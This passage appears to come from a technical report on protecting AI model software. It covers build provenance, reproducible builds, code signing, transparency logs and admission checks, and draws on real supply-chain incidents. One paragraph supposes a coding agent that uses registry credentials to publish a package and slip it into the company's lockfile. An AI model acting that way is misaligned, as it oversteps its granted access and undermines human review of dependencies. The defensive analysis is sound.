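A verifier first checks the signature and whether the signer is allowed to sign records for the named builder. For example, it should reject a record that names GitHub's build service but is signed with Google's key. It then hashes the file and compares the result with the record's subject field.

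The external parameters need the closest attention. If the person requesting a build can pass options to the compiler, they could allow floating-point shortcuts that slightly change every attention score, even though the reviewed code stays the same. SLSA recommends keeping such options in a file next to the source, where reviewers see them and the source hash covers them. It also recommends that verifiers reject any record with a parameter they don't recognise.

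The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level. If a build script downloads something that nobody declared, the record may omit it. Cutting off network access during compilation prevents most of these omissions.

### What the SLSA build levels rule out

SLSA's *Build* grades build systems on a scale separate from the one for review.

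| Level | What it requires | What it rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A provenance record | Honest mistakes, such as releasing a revision that nobody merged | A forged record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Replacing the binary after the build | A hostile job that interferes with other jobs or reaches the signing key |
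| 3 | Isolation of each build from other builds and from the signing key | Tampering during the build by other users or with stolen passwords | Malicious source code, a compromised compiler, or an attacker who controls the build service |

Level 2 is meant to expose tampering like the attack on Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools. According to SLSA, the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded the company's program. Anyone who checked provenance would have seen that the file did not come from the expected build. But SLSA also says that forging a Level 2 record may be easy for someone who tries. The level mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, rather than foreign intelligence services.

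### Malicious packages with valid provenance

An attack on TanStack in May 2026 publicly demonstrated the difference between Levels 2 and 3. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for web applications, distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's account of the incident, in which attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The advisory on GitLab describes the payload as credential-stealing malware. The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral.

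Every malicious TanStack version had valid provenance, with the correct repository, build procedure and builder. SLSA (2026) explains that an outsider's proposed change and a later release build shared a cache of downloaded packages, which carried the outsider's code into the release job. TanStack's release process depended on such changes not affecting later release builds. The release job also held the credential for signing and publishing in its memory, where the attackers' code could read it.

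Several reports described the malicious packages as meeting SLSA Level 3, but the SLSA project disagrees, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the reachable credential. The project has an interest in this reading, since it clears the top level of its own specification of blame, but the written requirements support it.

Checking for the expected builder would not have protected TanStack's users, because the malicious packages came from that builder. The one visible anomaly was that both build runs that published malicious versions failed. A test step had caught a problem, but the packages had already been published by then. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

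Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that less than a month later, on 1 June 2026, an attack compromised at least 32 packages in a namespace belonging to the software company Red Hat. The attackers had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious revisions that no reviewer saw. Red Hat's genuine build procedure then compiled them and issued accurate provenance. A perfect Level 3 builder would have done the same, so better isolation would not have prevented the attack.

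The assumption that builds start only from reviewed code failed at Red Hat. A verifier can test this assumption by requiring both the provenance record and a certificate of two-party review for the exact revision named in that record.

### Rebuilding and comparing

Provenance is only as trustworthy as the service that signs it. The intruders at SolarWinds controlled the build server. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable builds* that the intruders left the source repository untouched, so only a forensic inspection of the build machines eventually revealed the change. The company had assumed that its build server compiled what the repository contained. If a compromised server also signed provenance, it could sign a false record.

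One defence is to have several parties compile the same source on separate machines and compare the hashes of the results. If B₁ and B₂ are two independently built binaries, everyone checks that

H(B₁) = H(B₂)

If several builders must produce the same binary from the approved source, an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical output. Customers cannot rebuild the binary if the company keeps its source secret, but the company can run two build systems under different administrators and refuse to deploy a binary unless both produced it.

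Rebuilders also have to start from the right files. In 2024, attackers put a malicious file in the release archive of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. The file was not in the repository, but people who compiled from the archive assumed that the two matched. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that maintainers of such projects often prepare some build files by hand and add them to a release archive, from which others compile the program. Ten independent rebuilds from the XZ archive would have produced the same malicious binary, whereas a build from the repository at a fixed revision would have left the malicious file out.

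Making a build reproducible can take years. Compilers insert timestamps or file paths into their output, and parallel steps finish in a different order each time. A package is also reproducible only if all its dependencies are. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Linux distribution Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that did not rebuild identically fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining packages are probably the hardest to fix.

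Some files cannot be built reproducibly. A firmware image may contain a signed component, and many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so the image differs on every build. Removing the randomness could expose the private key.

A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers builds for a service whose model owner, cloud provider and customer do not fully trust one another. If one of them does the build alone, the others cannot rule out a hidden addition. A reproducible build solves this if compiling the program, packing it into a container and converting the container into a TEE image are all reproducible. The paper also gives two alternatives to reproducible builds.

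The parties can analyse the finished binary and compare it with the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention BinDiff, a tool that matches up the functions in two compiled programs. An analyst could compile a reference copy from the source and check where the two binaries differ. If they differ only in a timestamp, she can probably accept the binary, but a function for sending data over the network that appears in only one of them would be a serious finding. Each comparison takes skilled labour, and a small malicious change may look like the work of an optimising compiler. Accelerator binaries are even harder to analyse because NVIDIA publishes little about the native instructions of its GPUs.

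Alternatively, the parties can use a binary from a third party or an open-source project that others have already checked by rebuilding or analysing it. This spreads the work over many users, but each may assume that somebody else has done the checking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that users need to confirm that the assurances are genuine. A vendor's signature on a ready-made accelerator library is not enough by itself, because it proves only who released the file.

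### A compromised compiler

Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack that survives both source review and rebuilding. Most compilers are written in the language they compile, so each new version is built by running the old binary on the new source. A compromised compiler binary could add a back door whenever it compiles a particular program, such as the attention operator. It could also detect when it is compiling the compiler's own source and add the code for both behaviours to the new compiler. Every later version would then inherit the attack, even though the source contains nothing suspicious. Independent parties who rebuilt the attention operator with this compiler would get identical binaries, all containing the back door.

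David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Write X(s) for the binary that compiler X produces from source s. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T the second compiler. The tester computes

B₁ = T(s)

B₂ = B₁(s)

and checks whether B₂ = A.

B₁ and A contain different bytes because T chooses different machine instructions. But if A is a faithful translation of s, so is B₁, and the two must produce the same output when they compile s. B₂ therefore equals A(s). If A was also built with itself, A(s) = A, so B₂ should match A exactly. If A contains a hidden trick that is not in s, B₂ will lack it and will not match A.

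The test needs a deterministic compiler and a second compiler that does not contain the same trick. The second compiler can be slow and have unrelated faults, as long as it translates s correctly. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source.

### Why accelerator compilers are hard to reproduce

The most basic difficulty is that NVIDIA does not publish the source of the tool that turns PTX into a cubin, so outsiders can neither rebuild the tool nor apply diverse double-compiling to it. A company can still pin the tool by hash, run the same copy on two separate build systems, and compare the outputs. This comparison would expose a tampered build machine, but not a fault or a back door in the tool. It would also have missed the TPU compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, since every machine with the same compiler would have made the same mistake.

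Performance tuning can also make two builds of the same source differ, even when no one has tampered with either. Some accelerator compilers time several versions of an operation on a real chip and keep the fastest. When two versions are almost equally fast, small timing fluctuations can decide which one ends up in the binary. The company could save the tuning choices from one run in a file, have someone review it, and use it as a pinned input to every later build. The choices go out of date when the hardware changes, and someone then has to run the tuning again.

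A fatbin may hold code for four generations of GPU, and if one of the four differs by only a timestamp, the hash of the whole container changes. Comparing the cubins separately would show that three match and where the fourth differs. When the driver instead compiles PTX on the server at run time, the final instructions never pass through the build service, so the company cannot check them by rebuilding.

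### Building inside a TEE

In a newer approach, a chip attests to the build, so nobody has to repeat it. Hugenroth and colleagues run each build in a fresh TEE, which prevents the host machine and its administrators from interfering. Inside the TEE, a small observer program runs the build job in a sandbox so that the job cannot alter the observer. The observer records the hash of the source before any project code runs and does not allow it to be changed later. When the job ends, the hardware signs a statement that covers the startup image, the source hash and the hash of the output.

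In tests, building in the TEE added about 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds about 14% longer in the default configuration. A one-minute compilation would take about 110 seconds, and a one-hour one about 69 minutes. A hardened sandbox raised the slowdown to as much as 68%. Some small builds ran faster in the TEE, probably because it kept all files in memory. The prototype also built five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. None of the test programs was accelerator code, so the figures are of little use for judging compilers that time their output on a GPU. For those, the GPU would also have to be inside the protected area.

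Kettle applies the idea to the standard provenance format. The chip's attestation report has a 64-byte field that software can fill in. Kettle puts the hash of the provenance record in one half and a number identifying the build request in the other. The hardware's signature on the report also serves as the signature on the record, so the build service has no separate signing key to steal. Kettle doesn't yet have the inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as future work. By Hugenroth and colleagues' reasoning, a hostile build script might therefore be able to tamper with the record from the inside.

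TEE builds move trust from the build service to the chip maker. Arko and Asad do not claim that Kettle protects against invasive physical attacks on the machine or flaws in the TEE itself. A company that fears SL5 attackers has to account for both. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with reproducible builds by having TEEs from three different chip makers build the same program. If the hashes match, the result is sound as long as any one of the three makers is trustworthy.

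Thompson's question also applies to the TEE's startup image, because somebody had to build it. Both teams answer it with reproducible builds. A company would then have the much smaller job of making one image reproducible rather than all its software.

A chip's signature also helps where the source must stay secret, as it usually will at an AI company. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the TEE builder takes private source S and private settings C, produces a binary B, and signs a statement containing

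(H(S), H(C), measurement of B)

An outside auditor sees only these values. If someone the auditor trusts has read the source code with hash H(S), the auditor knows that the binary was built from that code, without receiving a copy of the source or the binary. The builder program, however, must be open source and reproducible, or its own binaries must be public.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes replacing the chip maker's word with a mathematical proof that a given compiler turned a given source into a given binary. Stronger assurance of this kind usually takes more computation, as the paper acknowledges, so the method is probably impractical for large accelerator compilers for now.

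### Code from outside

All of these methods establish that the binary came from the listed inputs, but people outside the company wrote most of those inputs. A SLSA level applies to one package and does not cover its dependencies. If a Level 3 build of the attention operator includes a library that somebody compiled on a laptop, the operator still counts as Level 3. A company has to check each dependency separately, including indirect ones.

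The risk of including a malicious package grows with the number of outside packages. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is 3% with 30 packages and 26% with 300 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Pattern Labs and Anthropic accordingly advise starting from an empty container, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing those. They extend the advice to build tools, citing a 2016 conference talk that showed a build had fetched its tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

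Pinning by hash protects well against a package that turns malicious later. A company whose lockfile listed an older TanStack version would not have received any of the 84 malicious versions until an engineer updated the file. The company could also wait a week before adopting any new release, in the hope that others find any malware first. That delay would also apply to urgent security fixes, so someone needs the authority to make exceptions. Pinning does not protect against a package that was already malicious when it was pinned, because its hash will still match.

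A coding agent may propose new dependencies as well as new code. If it also held credentials for a public registry, it could publish a package there and then add that package to the company's lockfile. An agent that works on accelerator code should therefore have no credentials for public registries, and a person should approve every new or updated dependency it proposes. Reviewers easily skip over lockfile changes because the version numbers and hashes mean nothing to them. The build service can help by refusing any package missing from an internal store that only a few people can add to.

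## Signing keys, signatures and public logs

Once the build service has compiled the attention operator, the company signs the file so that its servers can recognise it as approved. A valid signature ties the file's exact bytes to the company's private key, but it does not show whether the company has since withdrawn the file or released a newer version.

A signature on a file's raw bytes doesn't show what the file is for. Suppose engineers sign a test build of an operator, and that build writes every query to disk for debugging. An insider could load it on a production server and the signature would still verify. Companies avoid this by signing a short manifest that holds the file's hash, name, version, chip generation and purpose. Using separate keys for test and production is safer still, because a production server will then reject a test build even if its manifest is wrong.

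### Who holds the key

Malware can copy a private key from an engineer's laptop. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates a key and keeps it inside. A server sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature. An attacker who breaks into that server can obtain signatures while they have access, but cannot copy the key and use it later.

That protection ends when somebody moves the key. eMudhra is a certificate authority, a company that issues certificates, or signed statements tying a public key to a named owner. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that the company generated 16 keys on one vendor's HSMs on 30 April 2025, intending to move them to another vendor's. Transfers between vendors are difficult, so its staff wrote a Python script that read each private key into an ordinary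 computer's memory. A faulty line in the script kept only the first byte of eight of the keys. Each of those eight had fewer than 256 possible values, so anyone could try them all, and The Hacker News worked out all eight from the public certificates.

The weak keys produced valid signatures, and they passed two rounds of audits because nobody had compared the certified keys with the ones the HSMs first generated. In October 2026, eMudhra revoked the eight issuing authorities that used them. In November it revoked eight more, two of which issued code-signing certificates. The keys of these eight were full length, but they had also passed through the computer's memory, and the company could not show that it had followed its own rules for handling them. It would have been safer to generate new keys inside the new HSMs and never move the old ones.

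An HSM signs any hash that an authorised machine submits, so companies often put a signing service in front of it. The service hashes the operator binary itself and passes the hash to the HSM only after checking the provenance record and the certificate of two-party review for the revision named in that record. Engineers can request a signature but cannot reach the HSM directly. The service's rules matter as much as the key, so any change to them also needs a second person's approval.

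The signing job should also not run outside code. On 31 March 2026, a GitHub job that OpenAI used to sign its macOS applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, an open-source library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps, and to the material for notarization, Apple's separate approval of each app. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but replaced it anyway. The job had referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed hash, and had no minimum age for new packages.

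OpenAI's signing keys were exposed again within weeks. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware from the TanStack attack reached two employees' devices and, through them, some internal source repositories that contained signing certificates for the company's products. The two devices did not yet have the package controls whose rollout OpenAI had sped up after the Axios incident. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates and no compromise of its production systems, but it re-signed all its applications. Both incidents involved apps for customers' devices, not the software on its accelerators. A company that kept the keys for its operator binaries in a repository would run the same risk, because anyone who can read the repository can copy them.

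### Two signers out of three

Some keys are too important for one person or service to use alone. In a 2-of-3 scheme, three people hold parts of a key, and any two of them can sign together.

The small RSA key from earlier shows how this can work. The private key was 7, the attention operator's hash was 4, and the signature was 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold a separate share for each colleague, and the two shares that any pair uses to sign together add up to 7.

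| Pair | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Ana and Chloe | 1 | 6 |
| Ben and Chloe | 5 | 2 |

If Ana and Ben sign, Ana computes 4³ mod 33 = 31 and Ben computes 4⁴ mod 33 = 25. Multiplying the results gives 31 × 25 mod 33 = 16, the same signature as before, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Neither of them sees the whole key. Real schemes use very large random shares, so that one person's shares reveal nothing useful about the key. The best ones let the three devices create their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists anywhere.

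Suppose any two of three people can sign, and each has a 1% chance of having their shares stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets enough shares to sign is about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), compared with 1% for a key held by one person. Requiring two out of two would be safer against theft, but signing would be impossible more often. If each person is unavailable 5% of the time, a pair cannot sign almost 10% of the time, compared with 0.7% for two out of three. The theft figure is too low if all three people use the same kind of laptop under the same administrator.

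The verifier receives an ordinary signature, so a chip that already checks signatures needs no change. The signature does not show which two people signed, so the company has to keep its own record. Alternatively, each person can have a separate key, and the verifier can require two valid signatures. This shows who signed, but the verifier must be able to apply the two-signature rule.

Two honest people can still sign the wrong file if a compromised computer shows both of them a false description of it, so each should compute the hash on a separate machine. That is practical for a firmware release every few months but too slow for hundreds of operator binaries a day. A common compromise is for people to hold shares of a root key and use it only to certify the automated signing service's key. If an attacker takes over the service, the people holding the shares can certify a new key without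 replacing the root key on every server.

### Certificates that last minutes

Long-lived keys are laborious to look after. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, let developers sign their uploads with such keys, but few did, probably because managing the keys took continual effort and slowed uploads. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, replaces the long-lived key with an identity. A build job that signs through it goes through these steps:

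1. The job creates a new key pair for this one signature.
2. The build platform gives the job a token, a short signed message stating which project and build procedure it belongs to.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the binary, and a public log records the signature and the time.
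5. The job discards the private key.

When a server checks the binary months later, the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the job signed the binary while the certificate was valid. The server must also check the identity in the certificate, because anyone with an account at a supported login provider can get a certificate. Google recommends Sigstore as the default for signing machine learning models, and released a software library for this with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

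When there is no key to steal, an attacker can steal an identity token instead. SLSA reports that the TanStack intruders read such a token from the release job's memory and used it to sign their packages through Sigstore. The ten-minute limit did little to stop them because they published everything in six minutes.

Long-lived certificates are similarly vulnerable when the certificate authority delivers them. In April 2026, an attacker sent support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) explains that the attacker then used the support portal to read the initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. An initialization code and an approved order were together enough to obtain a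 customer's code-signing certificate. The attacker used the certificates to sign malware without stealing a key from any of those customers.

### Expired and revoked certificates

An expiry date can limit the damage from a stolen key only if verifiers enforce it. NVIDIA learned of an intrusion into its systems on 23 February 2022, according to a company statement in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). A criminal group called Lapsus$ then leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates. Both had already expired, one on 1 September 2014 and the other on 26 July 2018, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022).

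Even so, at least two programs not written by NVIDIA appeared in VirusTotal, a database of malware samples, with signatures from a stolen certificate. Windows would still run some of them as drivers. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) quotes a Microsoft policy that accepted drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015, if an approved authority backed the certificate. Vumetric applies the policy only to the older certificate, but by NVIDIA's dates the newer one became valid on 27 July 2015, two days before the cutoff, so it may have qualified too. Users could have mistaken malware for an NVIDIA update and installed it.

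A verifier could have caught this by requiring proof of when each signature was made. An independent timestamping service can sign the hash and the current time, and the verifier accepts only signatures dated while the certificate was valid. A signature made in 2022 with a certificate that expired in 2014 would fail, while software signed in 2013 would keep working.

The owner or issuer of a stolen certificate that is still valid has to revoke it, which means telling verifiers to stop trusting it. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* points out that revocation happens only after someone notices malware signed with the certificate and alerts Microsoft. Revocation also affects honest users. OpenAI announced the Axios incident on 10 April but left the old certificate in force until 8 May, because revoking it could stop people from installing genuine apps or launching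 them for the first time. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would refuse a fake app by default, although a user could override the warning.

A company that runs its own servers controls every verifier, so it can revoke a stolen key everywhere within minutes. But if that key signed all of its operator binaries, servers would refuse them all the next time a job started. The company would have to re-sign them before revoking the key, or accept an outage. It could limit the disruption by using different keys for different parts of its software and practising the re-signing before an emergency. Trustworthy signing times would also help, since the company could reject only the signatures made after the theft.

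### Old versions with valid signatures

Revoking a key is a drastic way to withdraw one bad file. Suppose the company discovers that the constant 0.125 gives wrong results for its wider model, and releases a corrected operator signed with the same key. Release 7 still has a valid signature, so an insider who wants to degrade the model could load it again and the server would accept it. This is a rollback attack, and it can restore a known security hole as easily as a numerical mistake.

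The usual defence is a minimum version number. The signed manifest carries a version v, and the server stores a minimum m. It runs the file only if

Verify(pk, H(manifest), σ) = accept and v ≥ m

Operators sometimes have good reasons to go back to an older release, so companies often use a separate security version number that increases only when a release fixes a security problem.

| Release | Change | Security version |
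|---|---|---|
| 7 | Uses the constant 0.125 | 2 |
| 8 | Calculates the factor again | 3 |
| 9 | Runs faster, but sometimes crashes | 3 |

Once every server runs release 8 or later, the company raises the minimum to 3. If release 9 then crashes, the company can return to release 8 but not to release 7. Raising the minimum too early would lock out any server that had not yet updated.

The minimum security version must be stored where an attacker cannot change it. An administrator could lower it in an ordinary file, so chips often record it in fuses, tiny circuits that the chip can blow but not restore. The number can then only rise. Another reason to raise the security version rarely is that a chip has a limited number of fuses and a mistaken increase is permanent.

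### A flaw in the check itself

All of this assumes that the verifier checks signatures correctly. In 2024, Google researchers found that AMD's processors did not correctly check signatures on microcode, low-level instructions inside the processor that the manufacturer can update. The flaw affects the host, whose processor may provide the TEE that protects the model.

Solar Designer's (2025) post to a security mailing list, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduced the researchers' explanation of the flaw. A signature covers a file's hash, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can produce two files with the same hash. Instead of a hash function, AMD had used a message authentication code, which protects messages between parties who share a secret key. It does not stop someone who knows the key from producing two files with the same result, and every chip had to hold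 the same key to run the check. The key was an example from a NIST publication, and AMD had reused it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4.

In the small RSA example, this is like writing a different operator whose hash is also 4. The genuine signature, 16, is then also valid for the forged file, so the attacker never needs the private key. Storing AMD's key in the best HSM available would not have prevented this.

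Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December, and both disclosed it on 3 February 2025, according to the advisory that Solar Designer reproduced. An attacker needed administrator rights on the host, but TEEs exist to protect data even from the host's administrators. AMD rated the flaw as high severity and added its newer Zen 5 chips to the affected list in April 2025. According to a later AMD bulletin, reproduced in the server maker MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025), AMD had received no reports of the attack on any system.

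AMD replaced the function with a secure hash, and a separate security processor now installs the corrected check before the main processor can load an update. Customers can check whether a server has the fix by having software inside the TEE compare the version number in the chip's attestation report with the minimum AMD lists for that chip family, such as hexadecimal 18 for its Milan processors.

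### Public logs

Someone with a stolen key can sign a file and send it to a single server, and the company may never learn that the signature exists. A transparency log, a public append-only record of signatures, makes such a signature harder to hide. Servers reject any file that lacks proof of an entry in the log, so the thief has to publish the signature before using it.

The log has to prove that an entry exists without sending everyone the whole record. It does so with a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs as Kettle does with a build's inputs. For eight entries with hashes h₁ to h₈, the log operator computes:

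h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₄, h₅₈)

The log operator signs the root. If the attention operator is entry 3, its inclusion proof consists of h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₈. The server computes h₃ from the entry, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₄, and combines that with h₅₈. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log.

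A proof that an entry is in the log needs three hashes for a log of eight entries, and one more each time the log doubles. A log of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 960 bytes, whereas the full list of entry hashes would take about 34 GB. The company can attach the proof and the signed root to the operator binary, so a server without internet access can check them.

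A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing old ones. Suppose a server saved the root when the log had four entries, which was h₁₄. When the log has eight, the operator sends h₅₈ and the new root. The server computes H(h₁₄, h₅₈) and checks that it equals the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the two values would not match. Consistency proofs for large logs are only about a kilobyte long.

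A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each consistent with itself, and show the forged entry only to the victim. Sigstore's public log prevents such split views only if people who see different copies compare their roots, though Google writes that the log makes them impossible. Some logs therefore use witnesses, independent organisations that check each new root against the last one they saw and add their own signature. A server that requires signatures from several witnesses will reject a root that the operator showed to nobody else.

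The owner of a signing identity also has to monitor the log, because it can contain malicious entries and only the owner knows which files it meant to sign. The owner can run a program that checks each new entry under its identity and raises an alarm if the entry doesn't match a build. This would reveal the use of a stolen key, but it would have missed the TanStack attack, in which genuine build jobs made the malicious signatures. To catch that attack, the maintainers would have had to compare the log with their planned releases and react within minutes.

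Even if each entry in a public log contains only a hash and a name, the dates show rivals how often a company changes its software. Some AI services accept this and log their software images so that customers can check them. A company unwilling to reveal how often its software changes could keep its log private and send only the roots to outside witnesses. Its own staff would then have to do all the monitoring, but even an administrator of the log could not delete an embarrassing entry once the witnesses had signed a root that covered it.

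## Checks that decide which programs may start on a server

The attention operator now has a signature, a provenance record and a log entry, but these protect nothing until a server refuses to run software that lacks them. Otherwise an engineer with permission to start jobs could ignore the pipeline and run a program from her laptop. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* gives innocent examples, such as a developer who deploys a test binary to production by accident, or someone in a hurry who skips the tests. Both people have permission to deploy, so the server has to check the software as well as their permissions.

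Companies control which programs may start on a server by running an admission check when someone asks to start a job. The best-documented example is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg distributes Google's programs across its data centres, in clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines.

### How Google checks a job

Every Borg job runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program and not to a person. Google grants permissions to these identities, so the identity of a mail service might be able to read stored mail while others cannot. The service's owners write a policy for its identity, and every job that runs under that identity must satisfy the policy. By default, Google applies three rules:

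- The code must be auditable, meaning traceable to readable source.
- The code must be submitted, which means that the build used a specified place in the company's official repository. Code there has generally passed review.
- The configuration must be submitted, so command-line flags and other startup settings go through the same review as code.

When an engineer asks Borg to start a job, Borg's central controller checks the job against the policy. If the job complies, the controller issues it a cryptographic credential, which the job later uses to prove its identity to other services, and starts it. Otherwise, Borg refuses to start the job, even if the engineer is authorised to run that service.

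The policy specifies provenance because signatures alone would be awkward to manage. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues at Google, considers a company that wants each service to run only code from its own repository. With plain signatures, the company would need one key per repository, and the build system would have to pick the right one each time. With provenance, the build system can sign every provenance record with the same key, and each policy lists the repository it accepts. After verifying a record, the check only has to compare it with the policy.

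Google first kept provenance records in a database and looked them up by the file's hash. Many builds produced an empty file, and because identical files have the same hash, the database held millions of records for it. Checking such a file took several orders of magnitude longer than the 100-millisecond target. When no record met the policy, the engineer got a message that none of 497,129 records complied, which did not help her fix the problem. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the provenance with the file instead.

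### Why the credential matters more than the launch

If the check could only block launches through Borg, an insider could bypass it by logging in to a machine directly and starting a program there. To prevent this, the company would have to close every other way of starting a program on every machine.

Tying the check to the credential makes that less urgent. An insider can still start a program some other way, but it will have no credential, so the store that holds the weights will reject its requests. The company now has to protect the controller that issues credentials and ensure that every store of weights or user data requires one.

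In 2019, Google described this kind of check as a move from job identity to code identity. Under job identity, trusting a service meant trusting everyone who could start a job in its name. Code identity instead lets the data's owner trust a specific piece of reviewed code that nobody can change without approval.

The credential still sits in the memory of the running program. An attacker who controls the host may be able to copy it and use it elsewhere, much as the TanStack intruders did with a token from a release job. The protection is also only as strong as the loosest policy among the identities that can read the weights. If a service that held no sensitive data is given access to the weights and nobody tightens its policy, an insider can run unreviewed code under its identity. A store of weights can guard against this by accepting only jobs that meet particular BAB requirements, an option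 Google gives data owners.

### Two jobs under one policy

Suppose the company's serving program runs under the identity `chat-serving`, the only one that can read the model's weights. Its policy has four rules:

1. The source comes from the main branch of the company's repositories, and two people approved the revision.
2. The main build service produced the container image, a package that holds the serving program and the files it needs, including the attention operator.
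3. The signed manifest gives the purpose as production and a security version of at least 2.
4. All startup settings come from a reviewed file in the repository.

The engineer starts a job with the reviewed settings file and release 7 of the operator, which contains the constant 0.125 and has security version 2. The provenance identifies an approved revision and the right builder, so the job receives its credential and loads the weights.

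An insider then starts a job with exactly the same image and adds one flag:

`--request-log=/mnt/shared/requests.txt`

The serving program has this debugging option, which writes every prompt to a file. The image is unchanged, so every hash and signature is valid. But the flag does not appear in the reviewed settings file, so the job breaks the rule on startup settings and gets no credential. Many companies would miss this. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a production binary from a locally modified copy of the code may deploy an unreviewed change to its configuration without hesitation.

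The policy does not catch the wrong scaling factor in the job that passed, because the job still complies after an approved edit to the settings file loads the wider model. Google's 2019 list of possible checks includes whether the binary comes from tested code. If the policy also required a recent test of this operator with this model, and that test compared the operator's output with a correct reference, the job would fail the check.

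### Emergencies and outages

Strict rules can prolong an outage, so Google has an emergency flag that overrides the check. An engineer who uses it must give a justification. BAB logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service.

Spradlin and colleagues warn that attackers may also use the override, and that its use must be rare enough for someone to investigate each case quickly. When model weights are at risk, that means within minutes, because a model with 500 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 1 TB, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A company could require a second person to approve any override for an identity that can read the weights. Many emergencies don't need an override, because engineers can return to an older release that still complies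 with the policy.

The checking service can also go down. According to Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*, Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second. If each launch needed its own check and the service was down 0.01% of the time, about 400,000 launches a week would be affected. Spradlin and colleagues say that companies often need to let jobs start when the service is unavailable, especially while they are introducing the check. An attacker could then bypass the check by disabling the service. For jobs that read weights, it seems better to refuse to start them until the service is back. Jobs already running would continue as long as their credentials stayed valid, so users might not notice a short outage.

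Policies also change while jobs are running. At least once a day, BAB compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. If the company raises the minimum security version to 3 after correcting the attention operator, servers running release 7 could go unnoticed for up to a day, and would keep running it until somebody restarted them. That may be acceptable for a small numerical error, but for a serious security hole the company should restart the servers at once.

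Google also learned that checks that only report violations are of limited use. According to Lees and Chuvakin, the company introduced its policies in a dry-run mode that blocked nothing, and the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically move to enforcement after a brief trial.

### The same check in Kubernetes

Companies without Borg often use Kubernetes, an open-source system whose control plane starts containers on many worker machines. The control plane can send each request to an admission controller, a separate program that accepts or rejects it. Kubernetes (2023) advises against relying on manual checks of image signatures outside testing and suggests tools such as Sigstore's controller for production.

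In Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, each policy covers a set of images and lists acceptable signers. An image must satisfy every policy that covers it, but one valid signer is enough for each policy, so adding a signer to an existing policy loosens the check. An administrator who wants to require signatures from both the company's build service and its security scanner should write a separate policy for each. If one policy lists both, an attacker who compromises the scanner can approve any image that policy covers.

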